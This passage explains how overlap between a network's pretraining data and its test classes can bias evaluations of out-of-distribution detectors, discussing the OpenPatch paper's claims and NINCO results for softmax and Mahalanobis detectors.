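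The same score would be misleading as evidence about things that appear in none of the data used to build the system. A hospital might use a network pretrained on web photographs and later receive scans showing a medical device that did not exist when those photographs were collected. A test on objects that appear in the photographs could overestimate or underestimate how well the system detects that device, depending on the network and the detector.

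Comparing detectors on the same network makes the comparison fairer, but overlap can still help some detectors more than others. *OpenPatch* (2023), a paper on detecting unfamiliar 3D objects, argues that overlap does not matter in such comparisons because all the detectors share the advantage. In the NINCO results, however, pretraining helped the softmax score more on overlapping classes and the Mahalanobis distance more on the others, so the mix of classes affects which detector appears to gain more.

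As a more direct check, *OpenPatch* also repeats the pretraining without any class that matched or resembled the ID or test classes. Performance fell slightly, and the paper attributes most of the drop to the smaller amount of pretraining data. Replacing the removed examples with equally many from unrelated classes would test this explanation, because any remaining drop would be due to losing the related classes.
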